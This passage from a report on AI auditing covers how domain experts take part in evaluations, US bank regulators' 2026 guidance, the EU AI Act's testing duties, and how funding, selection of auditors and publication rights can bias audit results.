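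Experts and other outsiders were usually involved late. The most common ways of involving them were testing prototypes (42%) and ease of use (41%), after the main decisions had been made. When asked who decided which stakeholders to involve, 44% of respondents named the developers, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team. None of the ten interviewees had seen a company work out a system's purpose with its intended users or the people it would affect. One interviewee said that domain experts were there "to give us their professional OK".

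In van der Maden and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, 15 of 19 practitioners described working with experts, often throughout development. The two figures are hard to compare because the survey covered AI systems in general and counted only outside experts, while the interviews covered language-model products and included in-house experts. Practitioners who agree to an interview about evaluation may also take it more seriously than most. Neither study measured how often experts take part in formal audits.

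When experts do take part, a report should therefore state what they were allowed to decide. "Five pharmacists reviewed the chatbot" could mean that they wrote the criteria and could have stopped its release, or that they spent an afternoon trying a finished product. Kallina and colleagues describe an interviewee who felt pressure to get the answers management wanted. Readers would not learn of such pressure from a report that gives only the number of experts.

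### What banking regulators ask

US banks have long had guidance on checking their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the current version on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score is such an estimate, and a bank can compare it with later defaults. A language model that produced a credit score would apparently still be excluded, because the exclusion depends on the type of AI, not the type of output.

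The guidance is also not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. The three agencies said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC, acting alone, announced a framework for bank examiners (OCC's *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which the April guidance leaves out. It also covers ordinary chatbots, because "super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence.

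The framework assesses risk by what a system can do, not by how advanced it is. For example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). Uses with more serious consequences may call for more human oversight and independent validation. The framework's 16 components include testing, documentation and internal audit. But according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework does not create supervisory expectations for banks. Neither document sets binding requirements, so neither obliges a bank to consult domain experts.

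### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring, education and credit. Providers of these systems must test them before sale, against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. Article 15, as Owotogbe and colleagues summarise it, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

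These duties are easier to apply to scores than to text. The provider of a hiring model could set a minimum sensitivity and use past records to check whether the model meets it, but if the system writes assessments of applicants, its provider must first decide what makes an assessment accurate and who will judge it. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that such rules are not a working specification for an audit.

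The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Most providers must document how they tested a model and what they found. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them with adversarial testing. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Anyone relying on the high-risk rules should check which date applies to the system they are concerned with.

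The Act does not require a provider to have domain experts judge a system's outputs. It encourages "stakeholders' participation" in the design of AI systems. Kallina and colleagues quote this line as an example of a general requirement that leaves companies to work out the details. The line is in the chapter on voluntary codes of conduct, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. A provider could in principle test a system that gives loan advice without asking anyone who has worked in lending.

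### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

For most high-risk uses, the EU Act also lets providers assess their own systems. New York City's hiring law requires an independent auditor, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Paid experts can still give useful judgements. Pharmacists need to be paid for days of reading, and unpaid panels would exclude many people. The risk of bias is greater when future work depends on a favourable result. A fixed fee, agreed before testing and paid whatever the result, removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, though an expert may still hope to be hired again.

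The choice of experts can bias an audit even if every expert is honest. A company that knows which psychiatrists are lenient about disclaimers could fill a panel with them. It could also commission several audits and publish only the best one. A chatbot that should fail, but has a 10% chance of passing any one audit, has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent audits. Staufer and colleagues therefore ask how auditors were recruited, whether there was an open call, and whether independent third parties helped to select them. A public register that listed each audit before testing started would expose missing results. Ojewale and colleagues found no register of audit reports among the tools they catalogued.

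Experts may want to remain anonymous, especially if they criticise a company that could hire them. Staufer and colleagues would allow a report to describe the auditors' backgrounds as a group. This protects the experts, but readers can't check whether a particular expert has worked for the developer. An independent body could check each expert for conflicts of interest and publish only a summary.

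Publication rights matter most when the findings are bad. A confidentiality agreement can let a company block a report or remove its worst examples, so the report should state whether the company could do this and whether it did. Companies also control access, and one auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that they usually grant it to people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Other auditors worried that having to explain their plans before getting access gives companies time to prepare.

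Auditors who work without permission avoid that control but take other risks. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising with data donated by users. It first suggested that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required this, but withdrew that explanation after the commission called it inaccurate. Some auditors also feared prosecution under US computer-crime law for breaking a website's terms of service.

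Auditing from outside still has advantages. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that analysing outputs can reveal more than restricted inside access, because the outputs are what affect people. Pharmacists could find the painkiller chatbot's dangerous replies by using it as any patient would, but they would need the developer's help to learn whether the fault lay in the model, its instructions or its search step. An independent panel could therefore choose the questions and publish its ratings without the developer's approval, then give the developer a fixed period to explain the failures and correct factual errors.
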